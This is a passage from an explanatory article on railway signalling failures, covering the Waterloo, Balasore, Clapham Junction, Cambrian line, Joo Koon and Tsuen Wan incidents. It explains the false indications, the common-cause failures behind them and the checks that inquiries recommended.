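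On 13 August a tester at the signalling centre noticed that the C ends did not respond to the desk, and asked a colleague in the relay room to fix the problem. The colleague wrongly believed that the old combined circuit had moved to different terminals. His solution was to link the two sets of terminals with four wires, which RAIB thought he had probably fitted himself. The desk now worked both sets of relays, but the wires were still in place when trains returned the next morning. From then on, a real detector at one end of the points could energise the relay for another end.

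The points lay in the normal position throughout 14 August, so the reports happened to be true. RAIB reconstructed what happened that night:

1. At about 1:40 a.m. on 15 August, testers called the points to reverse. A and B moved, but C stayed normal because staff had secured it under a stationary engineering train.
2. When A and B reached reverse, the link made the relays report all three ends as reverse.
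3. The testers called the points back to normal. As A and B began to move, C's detector correctly registered that C was normal, and the link passed its current to the relay for A and B as well.
4. The interlocking treated this as proof that A and B had arrived, and cut power to the motor. Their rails stopped about halfway, unlocked.

So the false report both concealed the dangerous position and caused it, because the same report controlled when the motor stopped.

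Two trains entering the station pushed the loose rails aside, and the rails sprang back. At 5:40 a.m. the signaller set a route for a ten-coach train to Guildford. The display showed that the route was safe, and the driver received a green signal. He was travelling at about 15 mph when he saw that the rails were in the wrong position and braked. About three seconds later his train hit the engineering train at 13 mph. RAIB had no reports of physical injuries. It commended the driver, because drivers in that situation are not expected to check the points.

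### Balasore: a crossover whose indication was wrong

The accident in Odisha, eastern India, happened at Bahanaga Bazar station in Balasore district at about 6:56 p.m. on 2 June 2023, according to the Commission of Railway Safety (2026), the official investigator. Staff had been replacing an electric lifting barrier at a nearby level crossing, gate 94. Angikar's *Odisha train tragedy*, a press account of the inquiry report, states that this work took place between 4:20 and 4:50 that afternoon.

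The Coromandel Express, from Shalimar to Chennai, received a green signal to run straight through the station on the main line. But the crossover ahead, a pair of points numbered 17A/B, was set for the loop line, where a goods train was standing. Frontline reports that the express took the loop and hit the goods train at full speed. Telangana Today, quoting the inquiry, adds that the express's derailed coaches struck the last two coaches of another express passing on the opposite main line. In July 2023 the government told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2023), that 295 passengers had died, 176 had suffered grievous injuries and 451 had suffered simple injuries.

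The Commission of Railway Safety attributes the wrong signal to lapses in an earlier alteration to the circuits in a signalling hut at the north end of the station and in the work on the barrier. Angikar explains that the alterations disconnected the crossover's indication from the actual position of the points. The interlocking therefore received a report that the crossover was set for the main line, and a green signal was correct for that input.

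Most of the published detail about the wiring comes from press accounts, which differ on when the trouble began. Angikar traces it to a change in 2018 that nobody added to the circuit diagram. Scroll reports that a diagram had been changed on paper and approved by 2015, and that wires inside a trackside box were mislabelled for years. In both accounts, the documents or labels no longer matched the wiring. The Commission later recommended giving each crossover's detection circuit its own cable with no intermediate connections. This suggests that work on a crossing barrier could affect the points because their circuits passed through terminals that staff also used for other equipment.

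### Counting the wires

A wire count is a simple check in which someone who did not do the work counts the wires on every affected terminal and compares the number with the drawing. At Clapham Junction, it would have shown two wires on a fuse that should have had one. Engineers found the two wires a few hours after the accident. When one of them pushed the loose end away from the relay, the voltage going out to WF138 disappeared.

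In May 1987, British Rail's Southern Region had issued a written instruction requiring an independent wire count. The technician did not expect anyone to check his work and had never been taught why an independent count mattered. His supervisor spent the day working with a gang on the track and never entered the relay room. The supervisor had not received the instruction and thought that installers counted their own wires.

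The testing engineer was responsible for making sure the wire count took place. He was filling a temporary post he had not wanted, and had not done a wire count for British Rail in at least ten years. He believed his job was only to test whether the equipment worked, but he signed a certificate stating that the work had been tested in accordance with the instruction. His predecessor, who had drafted the certificate, had only glanced through the instruction and had not tried to follow it.

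Hidden also blamed the working pattern for the original mistake. In the 13 weeks before the accident, 28 per cent of the workers sampled had worked every day and another 34 per cent had taken only one day off each fortnight. He concluded that the technician had probably been interrupted just before he was due to tape the wire and disconnect its other end, and that constant work had dulled his concentration.

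At Waterloo, a wire count was not due until the last night of the closure, about two weeks after trains had started using points 1524 again. The count would also have been hard to interpret, because the test desk had 664 wires permanently attached to the interlocking and the interlocking's drawings showed none of them. Anyone counting would have had to investigate many harmless discrepancies to find the four dangerous wires. RAIB did not treat the missing count as a cause of the accident, but warned that the incomplete drawings made such errors more likely.

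ThePrint reports that the inquiry into Balasore found that staff did not have an approved circuit diagram specific to the station, and that this led to the wrong wiring. Wrong wiring can pass a wire count if the diagram is also wrong. The Commission therefore recommended testing existing circuits before altering them, to check that they match the drawings.

### Comparing the indication with the track

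A correspondence test compares what the signalling shows with the physical state of the equipment. To test a set of points, staff move them to each position while one person watches the rails and another watches the indication. The testers do not need to know the wiring, so the test can find faults that the drawings do not show.

At Balasore, a full test of crossover 17A/B after the barrier work should have exposed the fault, because the indication no longer followed the points. The station panel alone could not expose it, and The Hitavada's *Seeking answers to train tragedy, Rlys for checks of signal points* cites an internal railway memo that reported no mismatch on the panel. The Commission did not say in its recommendations whether anyone attempted a correspondence test that afternoon, but it called for a separate team to check and test altered circuits before they return to use. The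 railway responded by requiring a final correspondence test with the assistant station master even after minor repairs and replacements.

According to ThePrint, the inquiry also found that the crossover had repeatedly behaved unusually before the accident, and that signalling staff could have acted if the station manager had told them. Wrong wiring had caused a similar incident at another station in May 2022. According to the inquiry report, quoted in Frontline, the accident at Bahanaga Bazar would not have happened if the railway had dealt with wrong wiring after that incident.

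Waterloo shows that a correspondence test has to put the equipment into the positions where a fault would appear. All three ends of points 1524 were normal when trains returned on 14 August, so the display would have matched the rails. The link gave a false indication only when the ends lay in different positions. That happened at about 1:40 the next morning, when the relays indicated that end C was reverse although it was secured in normal. But the testers were at Wimbledon, several miles away, and their work did not require them to monitor the indications for those points. They also believed that staff had secured all three ends.

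The test plan listed A, B and C among the points to be disconnected from their motors and clamped, which would have prevented the accident even with the unauthorised wires in place. The project's risk register listed the "project team" as responsible for this task, without naming anyone. The tester in charge assumed that the staff managing the track closure would do it, but they had been asked to secure only the points that the rule book required. C was secured because a project manager had separately asked for the points under the engineering train to be protected.

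For a signal such as WF138, the equivalent of a correspondence test is to simulate a train on each track circuit in turn and check that the signal turns red. WF138 would probably have passed this test on 27 November, because the old wire was not yet touching its terminal, but it would have failed after the relay replacement on 11 December. However, British Rail regarded the replacement as a like-for-like exchange, which did not require a testing engineer, and the technician was acting as his own supervisor.

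This is why the testing engineer's functional test at Clapham Junction could not replace a wire count. A functional test checks that the equipment responds as designed when operated. It can show that a circuit works at the time, but it may not reveal a loose wire that could change the circuit later.

### Testing by someone else

Britain's signalling rules divide design, installation and testing among different people, so that one person's misunderstanding does not pass through all three stages. At Waterloo, the man in the relay room designed and tested the change, and probably installed it too, so no one else checked his mistaken belief about the circuit.

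He had several safe options. For a change needed only during his shift, he could have used test straps, numbered wires that testers sign out and must account for before trains run. For anything longer, he could have raised a test log, which would have sent the problem to the signalling designers and reminded the tester in charge to remove the wiring. He told RAIB he had not used straps because he wanted the solution to last beyond his shift. He had copied a change another tester made at points 1514, but those points were inside the closed area and that tester had raised a log.

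His colleague at the signalling centre checked only that the indications now responded to the desk. The original mismatch had correctly shown that the desk and the interlocking were no longer compatible, and the wires hid this without correcting the cause. The colleague did not examine the wiring, and the testing standard did not require him to, because it separated his type of testing from work in the relay room.

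The desk had gone unreviewed in much the same way. In August 2016 Network Rail's project engineer asked why there was no process to keep the desk's design consistent with changes to the interlocking. He said the engineer responsible for approving both designs replied that the tester in charge was managing the desk's wiring. The approving engineer told RAIB that he had believed the desk would be completely disconnected whenever trains were running, but only its switch panel was disconnected, and the 664 wires stayed attached. If the interlocking drawings had shown these wires, the designers who split the detection circuit in 2017 would probably have noticed the effect on the desk.

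### RAIB's comparison of Waterloo with Clapham Junction

Hidden's inquiry led to Britain's modern rules for designing, installing and testing signalling. In RAIB's *Report 19/2018* (2018), a statement issued with the Waterloo findings, the chief inspector called Clapham Junction a turning point in the history of Britain's railways. RAIB compared the two accidents directly:

| Clapham Junction | Waterloo |
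|---|---|
| Working practices had slipped to a dangerous level | Staff did not use the documented processes for design changes and testing |
| Full documentation was not available | The relay room contained old drawings that nobody had marked as superseded |
| Testing did not meet British Rail's standards | The procedure for changes during testing was not followed, and earlier testers had not queried the desk's undocumented wires |
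| Drawings did not accurately show the work to be done | The interlocking drawings omitted the desk's wires |
| Managers and staff did not communicate effectively | Testing managers knew the desk might not work correctly but did not tell everyone concerned, and nobody was given the job of securing the points |

In 1988 several of the people responsible for testing had not received the instruction on wire counts, or did not think it applied to them. By 2017, however, the rules were well established and staff were certified as competent in them. RAIB concluded that some people in the industry were forgetting why the rules existed, as those who remembered Clapham Junction retired or moved to other jobs. It based this on Waterloo and on an incident at Cardiff in December 2016, when a project team left disused points unsecured on a line that had reopened. Two cases are limited evidence of a decline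 across the industry, although in both, people departed from processes in which they had been assessed as competent.

The tester's history supports RAIB's view that technical certificates were not enough. He had lost part of his certification in 2012 for signing off a test as complete on someone else's assurance that it would be done. His next employer's plan to restore it mentioned "soft skills", but the recorded mentoring covered only technical skills. RAIB asked Network Rail and two contractors to develop and monitor staff's attitudes and judgement as well as their technical knowledge. *RAIB Report* (Stewart, 2022), a March 2022 letter from the rail regulator ORR, recorded all three recommendations as implemented.

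### Blame and repairs after Balasore

The Commission's technical finding about Balasore does not depend on who was personally at fault. Angikar reports that the Commission found lapses at several levels of the signalling department. Madhyamam's *Balasore accident* adds that the inquiry held signalling and station operating staff jointly accountable, and left possible outside interference for the Central Bureau of Investigation (CBI), India's federal investigating agency, to examine.

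In August 2023 the CBI told a special court that a senior signal engineer had carried out the work at gate 94 without the required approval, using the circuit diagram for a different crossing, gate 79. The Hitavada's *Level crossing repair work done at Bahanaga Bazar station without approval* (2023) reports that these allegations were disputed. They are compatible with the Commission's finding that staff lacked an approved diagram for the station, but that finding does not establish whether the engineer was responsible. Separately from the CBI's criminal case, the railway suspended seven officials and took disciplinary action, according to the railway minister's August 2024 statement to parliament, *Status of Balasore Rail Accident Enquiry Report* (Vaishnaw, 2024).

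The Commission made 14 recommendations and listed the railway's responses. In June and July 2023 the railway began checking its wiring records against equipment on site and issued new rules for altering signalling. These require staff to test the existing circuits first and to work from an approved diagram with an officer present. The railway also ordered separate recording of the physical relays, so that engineers can compare them with what the interlocking registers.

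Each set of points has one relay for "normal" and another for "reverse", and the two should never be energised together because the rails cannot lie in both positions. One of the Commission's recommendations was that the interlocking should check for this and, if it happened, block all signals over the points and shut down. After a committee studied the idea, the railway issued a revised detection circuit in August 2024 for use across the country. This check can catch only a contradictory report. It would not have caught the fault at Waterloo, where the false report was consistent because other circuitry kept the normal relays off while the points were called to reverse.

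The railway rejected a related proposal to block any command to move points to a position their relay already showed. The committee found that this would cause other problems, and the railway is relying on the revised circuit instead. The most extensive change would connect points and signals directly to the interlocking by optical fibre, without intermediate relays. The equipment for this was still on trial in the Commission's 2026 list.

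## The Cambrian line, 2017: a screen that showed speed limits the trains never received

On the Cambrian lines in Wales, a false report came from software instead of altered wiring. On the morning of 20 October 2017, four trains ran without the temporary speed limits that protected people at level crossings, while a screen in the control centre showed all the limits as in force. One train approached a crossing at 80 km/h (50 mph) where the limit was 30 km/h (19 mph). There was no accident. RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) found that a single software failure had stopped the limits from reaching the trains and also defeated the check that should have revealed this.

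### Speed limits by radio

The Cambrian lines run from Shrewsbury to Aberystwyth and along the coast to Pwllheli. Since 2011 they have been Britain's pilot for the European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS), which replaces trackside signals with radio messages. A computer at Machynlleth, called the radio block centre, sends each train a movement authority that includes the maximum permitted speed. A screen in the cab shows the driver this speed, and onboard equipment enforces it. Ansaldo STS, now part of Hitachi STS, supplied the system.

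On a conventional line, drivers learn of a temporary speed limit from a weekly notice, signs beside the track and a warning sound in the cab. The Cambrian lines have no such signs, because the speed on the driver's screen should already reflect the limit. Seven temporary limits were in force in October 2017, all to give people at level crossings enough time to see a train coming. A train travelling at 80 km/h instead of 30 km/h would leave a person 6 seconds instead of 16.

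Signallers set these limits through a separate system called GEST, from the French for a temporary signalling management post. A limit reaches the driver as follows:

1. A signaller enters an identity, a speed and a location at the GEST terminal, which stands between the two signallers' workstations.
2. The GEST server converts the location from kilometres to a distance from the nearest balises, which are transponders between the rails. It keeps the limit in memory and saves both versions in a database on disk.
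3. The server sends the limit to the radio block centre, which stores it.
4. The radio block centre includes the limit in the movement authorities it sends to trains.
5. The driver's screen shows the lower speed, and the train's equipment enforces it.

The radio block centre repeatedly reports back to the GEST server which limits it holds, and the server compares them with those the signallers entered. The terminal marks each limit on a map of the line, with green flags if the two records agree and red flags if they do not.

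### A program that stopped without an alarm

The software on the GEST server consisted of several threads, parts of a program that run side by side. One thread communicated with the radio block centre and another with the terminal. The "Operation thread" passed the limits between them in both directions and made the comparison that determined the colour of the flags.

The two communicating threads sent a message over their links every half-second, and an alarm sounded if either link was lost. Nothing monitored the Operation thread. That thread sent data to the terminal only when something had changed, so if it stopped, the terminal kept showing its last picture, whereas a track relay drops when its signal stops.

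RAIB concluded that a corrupted database had probably stopped the thread. The database held two records of each limit under the same identity, one for each way of expressing the location. When a server restarted or took over from the other, the Operation thread read the records and matched them. If an identity had changed in one record but not the other, the thread found no match and stopped. A mistake by maintenance staff, a software error or a disk fault could have changed an identity, but RAIB could not establish which, if any, had done so. The limits had uploaded correctly on 27 September, so any corruption must have happened after that.

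GEST had a standby server in case the active one failed. The standby copied the active server's database every five seconds and whenever the database changed. This kept the standby up to date, but it meant the standby could also copy a corrupted record.

Trains kept receiving the limits after the thread stopped, because the radio block centre had its own copy. A signaller who tried to change a limit would have seen the message "unable to communicate", but nobody needed to change one. The server also briefly displayed an "unknown exception" message on a terminal inside its cabinet, in a room where nobody normally worked. Neither the staff's training nor the user manual mentioned that message. The fault could therefore go unnoticed until the radio block centre lost its copy of the limits.

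### The restart of 19 October

Shortly after 11 p.m. on 19 October, a train at Machynlleth requested part of a movement authority that it had already given up. The radio block centre had since allocated that part to another train. Programmers had designed the centre to restart itself when it detected such a conflict, and to issue no movement authorities until staff returned it to service. Staff called this a "rollover" and dealt with 10 to 12 a year.

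The radio block centre kept permanent speed limits in non-volatile memory but temporary ones in volatile memory, so the restart erased only the temporary limits. GEST was supposed to detect the restart and send them again, but its Operation thread had stopped, so it sent nothing. The radio block centre then operated as if there were no temporary limits.

The restart was fail-safe in that it withheld permission to move. But a train that received no temporary speed limit could run at the line's normal speed, unlike a Metrorail train that received no speed command.

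Before trains could move again, the signallers had to compare the speed limits on the GEST terminal with a printed list kept beside it. If the two matched, they could click a button to unlock the radio block centre. The software was supposed to enable this button only if its own comparison also found no discrepancy. That night the terminal still held its data from before the restart, so every flag was green and every limit matched the list. The software had also wrongly enabled the button. Staff authorised normal working at about 11:19 p.m., and the last three trains of the day continued to their destinations.

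The flags behaved differently during the restart. Normally they turn red when GEST loses contact with the radio block centre, disappear when contact returns, and reappear in green one by one as the limits load. With the Operation thread stopped, they all reappeared together in green. Signallers were not required to watch this sequence, and RAIB found no evidence that anyone noticed the difference.

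The terminal was showing the limits that the signallers had asked for, instead of the limits that the radio block centre held. The two had matched before the restart, so the old display looked right. In *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, a letter from the regulator ORR, Stewart (2020) includes an account from HS1, the high-speed line between London and the Channel Tunnel, which uses a different design. HS1's interlockings hold its temporary limits and restore them after a restart. When the control-centre system restarts, it loads the current state from the interlockings before displaying it. HS1 concluded that the Cambrian failure could not happen there in the same way.

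### Four trains and one report

Passenger services began at 7:17 a.m. on 20 October. The first three trains crossed the affected section without their drivers reporting a problem. The fourth, the 8:52 a.m. from Machynlleth to Pwllheli, ran at roughly 80 km/h through a 30 km/h limit between Barmouth and Llanaber at about 10:02. Its driver then reported a fault with the information on his screen, and a technician discovered that no train was receiving temporary speed limits.

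Drivers were supposed to know the limits from their weekly notices and report any that did not appear on the screen. But the limit near Barmouth had been in force since 2014, and three drivers passed without reporting that it was missing. RAIB suggested that staff's reliance on the speed supplied by ERTMS may override what they remember from the notices. It called the lack of reports undesirable, but made no formal recommendation because the system was meant to be safe without relying on drivers' memory.

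The technician restarted the radio block centre at about 10:11, expecting GEST to reload the limits. When this and several other attempts failed, he called Ansaldo's support engineer. They tested the two GEST servers separately. With the server from the previous night back in control, they restarted the radio block centre and ran a test train. The terminal showed every flag in green, but the train received no limits. Staff eventually cleared the database, re-entered the limits by hand and confirmed with a test train that the limits reached the cab. Normal service resumed at 3:50 p.m.

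This test train was in effect a correspondence test for speed limits. It worked as a check because it showed the limits received in the cab, at the end of the path, without relying on GEST to report them.

During the recovery, staff had no instructions on what evidence to save, and they deleted the database and let new entries overwrite the server's event log. Few records of the original design survived, so Hitachi's engineers had to work out how the software operated by studying it. They built a replica in France, and of the failures they tried, only stopping the Operation thread reproduced the events of 19 October. A mismatched identity in the database could stop the thread. This is strong evidence for corruption, but RAIB could not exclude another trigger, such as a power disturbance or a timing problem. Whatever the trigger, the loss of one thread was enough to make both the upload and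 the check fail.

### Safety integrity levels and the signallers' check

Engineers grade safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the most demanding. For the ERTMS equipment beside the track, SIL 4 meant a tolerable rate of one dangerous failure in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years. No practical test could last long enough to demonstrate that rate, and complex software has too many combinations of conditions to test them all. The railway standards therefore also prescribe how engineers should specify, write and check the software.

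The radio block centre was designed to SIL 4, but GEST only to SIL 2. The difference mattered for the temporary limits, which GEST had to supply again after every restart. The permanent limits stayed in the radio block centre, and engineers had checked them during commissioning. Ansaldo's designers added the signallers' visual check to compensate for GEST's lower integrity.

The Operation thread handled both the upload and the information on the screen, so the screen was not the independent check that this reasoning required. Comparing every entry with the printed list could not show the signallers what the radio block centre held. A second signaller looking at the same screen would have had the same problem.

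### The arithmetic of a shared fault

Suppose that the upload fails after one restart in 1,000, and that the check also fails once in 1,000. These figures are illustrative and are not estimates for the Cambrian system. If the two failures are independent, the chance of both happening together is

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

The multiplication is valid only if one failure does not make the other more likely. Engineers often allow for common-cause failures with a number called the beta factor, written β, which is the fraction of a component's failures that have a shared cause. If each safeguard fails with probability *p*, a simple approximation for the chance that both fail is

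β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)².

The first term covers failures with a shared cause, and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. If a tenth of failures have a shared cause, the first term is 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001. The second is 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.00000081. The total is about one in 10,000, which is about 100 times the probability for independent safeguards.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both safeguards fail |
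|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | About 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 20% | About 1 in 5,000 |
| All | 1 in 1,000 |

At 10 per cent, the shared failures account for more than 99 per cent of the total, so making the separate failures ten times rarer would hardly change it. The designer has to reduce the shared failures, for example by giving the check its own source of data.

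Shares of this size occur in practice. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. They suggested beta factors of 11 to 20 per cent for equipment such as shutdown valves, gas detectors and pressure sensors, where an industry handbook had previously given 5 to 7 per cent. The results varied widely between installations and mostly concerned failures of physical equipment, so the figures do not apply directly to signalling software. They still suggest that engineers can seriously overestimate how independent their safeguards are.

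Rausand's lecture slides, *Common Cause Failures*, distinguish the root cause, which explains why one item failed, from the coupling factor, which explains why others failed with it. Coupling factors are similarities between the items, such as shared design, maintenance staff or software. On the Cambrian lines, the root cause was probably a corrupted record, and the coupling factor was the Operation thread.

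An average beta factor would also have understated the danger from this fault. Once the Operation thread had stopped, every restart of the radio block centre would remove the speed limits but leave them showing on the screen. Restarts happened about once a month, so the railway depended on the check far more often than it would have with a more reliable radio block centre. RAIB criticised this dependence separately from the software fault.

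### A safety case from an unfinished project

Ansaldo had adapted GEST from software for the Madrid to Lerida high-speed line, for use on both the Cambrian lines and the LGV Est, a new high-speed line in eastern France. The Cambrian safety case, the documented argument that the system was safe enough for use there, relied heavily on work for the French project. The Cambrian documents stated that the French version met its safety requirements and then assessed the differences between the two versions. They did not mention that the French design was incomplete and could still change.

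The French radio block centre at first kept temporary speed limits in volatile memory, as the Cambrian one did. Track maintenance staff in France set the limits from a terminal away from the signallers. After every restart, the signallers would have had to ask those staff to check the limits and unlock the system. To avoid this, Ansaldo moved the limits into non-volatile memory. The change also removed the danger that remained on the Cambrian lines, although that was not the reason for it. Ansaldo could later have made the same change in Wales, but considered it unnecessary because the signallers were checking the screen.

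The fault passed through three layers of review, the first of which was Ansaldo's own. Its hazard log required the data on the terminal always to be consistent with the data in the radio block centre. But neither the system requirements nor the software specification stated that the terminal's data must take a different path from the upload. Engineers in France wrote the specification and a team in Spain developed the software, probably without knowing that the paths had to be separate. The test for the consistency requirement did not cover a stopped thread, and Ansaldo could not produce a written analysis of that possibility. RAIB judged that either separate paths or a monitor on the Operation thread would have prevented the incident.

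The second review was by Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor. It noted that it had not seen a full independent assessment of the French version of GEST, and it classed this observation in its most serious category. Ansaldo replied that GEST had no safety case of its own because the French railway, SNCF, had not required one. Instead, Ansaldo supplied SNCF's review of a document about the whole French system. That review contained five issues about GEST, all closed. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted the review and closed its observation. It did so before the French system had entered service, and it did not learn of the later change to the memory.

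Network Rail, the client, carried out the third review. It countersigned the GEST safety report, and its panel of specialists considered the assessor's findings when deciding whether to accept the safety case. Once the assessor had closed its observation, the panel had less reason to notice that a product safety case was missing. Network Rail had not asked the assessor or its other review groups to examine the GEST requirements critically, and RAIB thought Network Rail probably lacked the experience to do so itself. A separate body checked compliance with the European technical specification, but the specification did not cover GEST's part of the system in detail.

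These reviews also depended on one another. The panel relied partly on the assessor, the assessor relied on SNCF, and SNCF had reviewed a different project at an earlier stage. Adding another reviewer who accepted the same documents would have done little to improve the chance of finding the fault.

In a statement issued with the report, RAIB's chief inspector, Simon French, compared such systems to a set of connected "black boxes". He said it can be hard to know how each one might fail, particularly when a railway has bought it off the shelf or taken it from another application. He said digital railways "need to detect when they have failed" and alert the people who need to know.

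### Repairs and recommendations

Soon after the incident, Network Rail required staff to enter all temporary limits by hand after a rollover and run a test train. It later replaced this with a second, deliberate restart, after which staff checked the upload on a maintenance logger connected to the system's internal data lines. Maintenance staff also began to check every day that trains were receiving the limits. The logger was already there in 2017 and could have provided a source other than the GEST screen for the signallers' check, but the original procedure did not use it.

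In March 2019 a software update removed the cause of the type of rollover that had occurred on 19 October. A year later, Network Rail reported that there had been no rollovers of any type since. The update meant that the temporary speed limits could disappear on fewer occasions, but they were still stored in volatile memory.

RAIB made five recommendations. ORR recorded what happened to them in letters by Stewart (2020, 2021, 2023, 2024).

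| Recommendation | Recorded outcome |
|---|---|
| 1. Network Rail should define the client's duties when it buys or modifies safety-critical software | Closed in March 2023, after the industry published a new standard |
| 2. Hitachi should review how it specifies and checks such software, including the need for separate data paths | Implemented by December 2020 |
| 3. Network Rail should improve how the industry records and shares lessons from software failures | Closed in March 2024, after the industry published a library of case studies |
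| 4. Network Rail and Hitachi should preserve data after a failure | Implemented by May 2021, with an instruction to save data before restarting systems after a wrong-side failure |
| 5. Hitachi should ensure that the correct limits are present after a restart, to SIL 4 | Closed in March 2024, with the new system in use since May 2022 |

The new standard covers the whole life of a system, according to *Client safety assurance of high integrity software-based systems for railway applications* by RSSB, the British rail industry's safety and standards body. It mostly collects existing good practice in one place, according to Stewart's 2023 letter. Network Rail's licence requires it to follow the standard or an equivalent, and the company was still developing guidance on how to apply it to projects of different sizes.

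The published evidence for the second recommendation is more limited. Hitachi told ORR that it now analysed multiple failures and had strengthened its process for reusing systems accepted elsewhere. ORR asked how the company recorded its analysis of degraded operation and used it to prevent errors. Hitachi referred ORR to its previous answer, a general description of its procedures. ORR was satisfied, but Hitachi did not explain in the published replies how it would now identify two safety functions that depend on the same thread.

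In response to the third recommendation, Network Rail's *Improving Railway System Safety* presents the Cambrian incident alongside other case studies. RAIB had also found that the industry's standard form for reporting signalling failures had no categories for the European system, years after the Cambrian lines began using it. The revised reporting standard, RSSB's *RIS-0707-CCS Iss 2*, now includes the European system.

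The fifth recommendation led to a design change. The radio block centre now keeps temporary speed limits in non-volatile memory, so they survive a restart without an upload from GEST. Hitachi also planned to manage the limits with the later French version of GEST, on separate servers from the train information display. In a 2024 letter, Stewart reported that tests showed the 2017 failure could no longer occur, but noted that testing cannot guarantee how software will behave. The formal claim of integrity therefore rests on compliance with software development standards. Yet the original system failed even though engineers had developed it under earlier versions of those standards, so the stronger reason for confidence is that a stopped thread in GEST can no longer erase the limits after a restart.

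## Joo Koon and the Tsuen Wan line: new train control laid over old signalling

Metros in Singapore and Hong Kong had collisions while replacing old signalling with communications-based train control (CBTC), in which trains report their own positions by radio. The French company Thales supplied the technology for both. A passenger train ran into the back of another at Joo Koon station in Singapore on 15 November 2017 because the new system had a false record of the train ahead. Two empty trains collided on a crossover near Central station in Hong Kong on 18 March 2019, during an overnight test. A backup computer had taken control without the data it needed to keep the trains apart, although the reports from the track were correct.

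### Joo Koon: a train without its protective zone

Singapore's East-West Line was changing from fixed-block signalling to CBTC in stages. The Tuas West Extension, a new stretch at the western end, had only CBTC. On the older part of the line, the old system controlled the trains while CBTC ran in the background. Westbound trains switched from the old system to CBTC at Pioneer station, one stop before Joo Koon.

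CBTC keeps other trains out of a zone around each train, which Singapore's officials called a protective "bubble". Land Transport Guru's *Joo Koon Train Collision*, an enthusiasts' account based on two official press conferences, describes two layers. The normal bubble relies on the train's equipment to report its position and length. If that equipment fails, the software treats the train as a "non-communicating obstruction" and forms a second bubble around it. The train can then move only under manual control, at no more than 18 km/h.

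The first train lost both bubbles early that morning:

1. It left its depot at 5:38 a.m. Before it joined the main line, its CBTC equipment developed a fault, probably a broken connection between the controllers at its two ends. CBTC then recorded it as a three-car train, although it had six cars. This removed the first bubble.
2. Near Clementi station it passed a set of points with a circuit that engineers had not yet modified for CBTC. This caused the software to cancel the second bubble.
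3. It ran to the eastern end of the line and back, with the old signalling protecting it throughout.
4. At Pioneer, CBTC took control. The driver found that the train would run only in the restricted manual mode and reported this. The plan was to let the passengers off at Joo Koon and return the train to the depot.

The train reached Joo Koon at 8:18 a.m. When staff opened the platform doors with a manual switch, a separate protection marked the whole platform track as occupied. The next train, running automatically, stopped 36 metres short. At 8:20 the first train's driver closed the platform doors to leave, which ended the protection. CBTC was left with only its record of a three-car train, so the track under the rear cars appeared clear. The second train, carrying 517 passengers, started automatically and hit the first at about 16 km/h.

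The platform protection ended when the doors closed, before the train had moved. BART in San Francisco keeps a block marked as occupied until it detects the train farther along, a safeguard that would probably have held the second train back.

*Written Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2018) reports that 37 people were injured and that all had left hospital within a week. The second train's driver had an emergency stop button but could not use it in time. *Oral Reply by Minister for Transport Khaw Boon Wan to Parliamentary Question* (Khaw, 2018), given two days after the written reply, says that neither the drivers nor the control centre had known that the software could remove a train's bubble. According to Land Transport Guru, they had been trained to believe that at least one bubble would always remain. They therefore had no reason to think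 that the next train might hit a slow train with a signalling fault.

### Two signalling systems on one line

On the day of the collision, Singapore's Land Transport Authority (LTA) blamed a "faulty signalling circuit" for removing the protection, in a statement reproduced in Stomp's *Joo Koon train collision*. Torque, a Singapore motoring magazine, reports the LTA's later finding that the circuit was incompatible with CBTC. It also reports that Thales modified the circuit and began correcting the software so that it would not remove bubbles inadvertently. Khaw called the software logic the root cause, because Thales had not anticipated this sequence of failures. His explanation is more convincing than the LTA's first one, because a line being converted will have some unmodified equipment, and protection that disappears when a train passes such equipment is not fail-safe.

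The old signalling worked properly, but it also hid the problem. The Straits Times (2017) explained in a graphic that the train could travel safely without its bubble as long as the old system was in control. For more than two hours, therefore, the missing protection had no effect on traffic. Drivers on that part of the line could not see the CBTC instruments and had to monitor only the old ones. Giam's (2017) critical commentary on the findings, *LTA’s explanation raises more questions than answers*, stressed that both bubbles had gone long before the collision.

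The false record became dangerous at Pioneer, where the system holding that record took control of the train. According to Land Transport Guru, Thales had kept the background CBTC isolated from the active CBTC until connecting them two days before the accident. This may explain why a fault from the old part of the line could now affect a train on the new part. Both systems could have passed separate tests without exposing this problem.

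CBTC had responded to the initial fault by restricting the train's speed, the driver had reported the restriction, and staff were taking the train out of service. But the speed restriction only protected other trains from the faulty one and did not stop another train from running into it.

### Tsuen Wan: a backup that did not know about the crossover

The old signalling did not contribute to the collision in Hong Kong. The operator, MTR, was testing its new system outside passenger hours and had disconnected the old one completely. *Investigation Report on Incident of the New Signalling System Testing* (2019), by EMSD, the government department that regulates railway safety, traces the collision to the way control passed between the new system's computers.

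Each of the line's two control zones had three computers with identical hardware and software. Computer A controlled the zone. Computer B was a hot standby, synchronised with A so that it could take over immediately. Computer C was a warm standby, which received only part of A's data and was in a different station with its own power supply. Two computers are usual, but MTR had asked for the third so that it could take over and keep trains running if both A and B failed.

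C was meant to receive only part of the data, to avoid a common-cause failure in which corrupted data disabled A and B and then, through a full copy, C too. In June 2017 the contractor, a joint venture of Alstom and Thales, discovered that its software was sending C everything. In July it changed the software to leave out six kinds of route data, which C was supposed to re-create for itself when it took control.

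One of the six was the data on conflict zones, which are pieces of track, such as crossovers, that only one train may use at a time. C's database held each zone's identity and the number of routes through it. When C took over, it had to combine these entries with current information from the signalling equipment, such as which trains and routes were using each zone. A programming error stopped the routine that did this from running, so C took control with no conflict zone at the Central crossover.

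The failure came from lost internal state, not a faulty sensor. C could locate both trains, but its data no longer included the conflict zone that kept one of them off the crossover, so it treated the crossover as if there were no conflict to prevent. Similarly, the Cambrian radio block centre applied no temporary speed limits after a restart erased them.

MTR's investigation panel reconstructed the switchover in a report annexed to the Hong Kong Legislative Council's paper on the accident, *2019年3月18日港鐵荃灣綫新信號系統測試事故* (2019). At about 2:34 a.m. staff turned off A and then B to simulate the double failure. C took over, cancelled every route and stopped every train, as the designers intended. Controllers then had to restart the trains one at a time.

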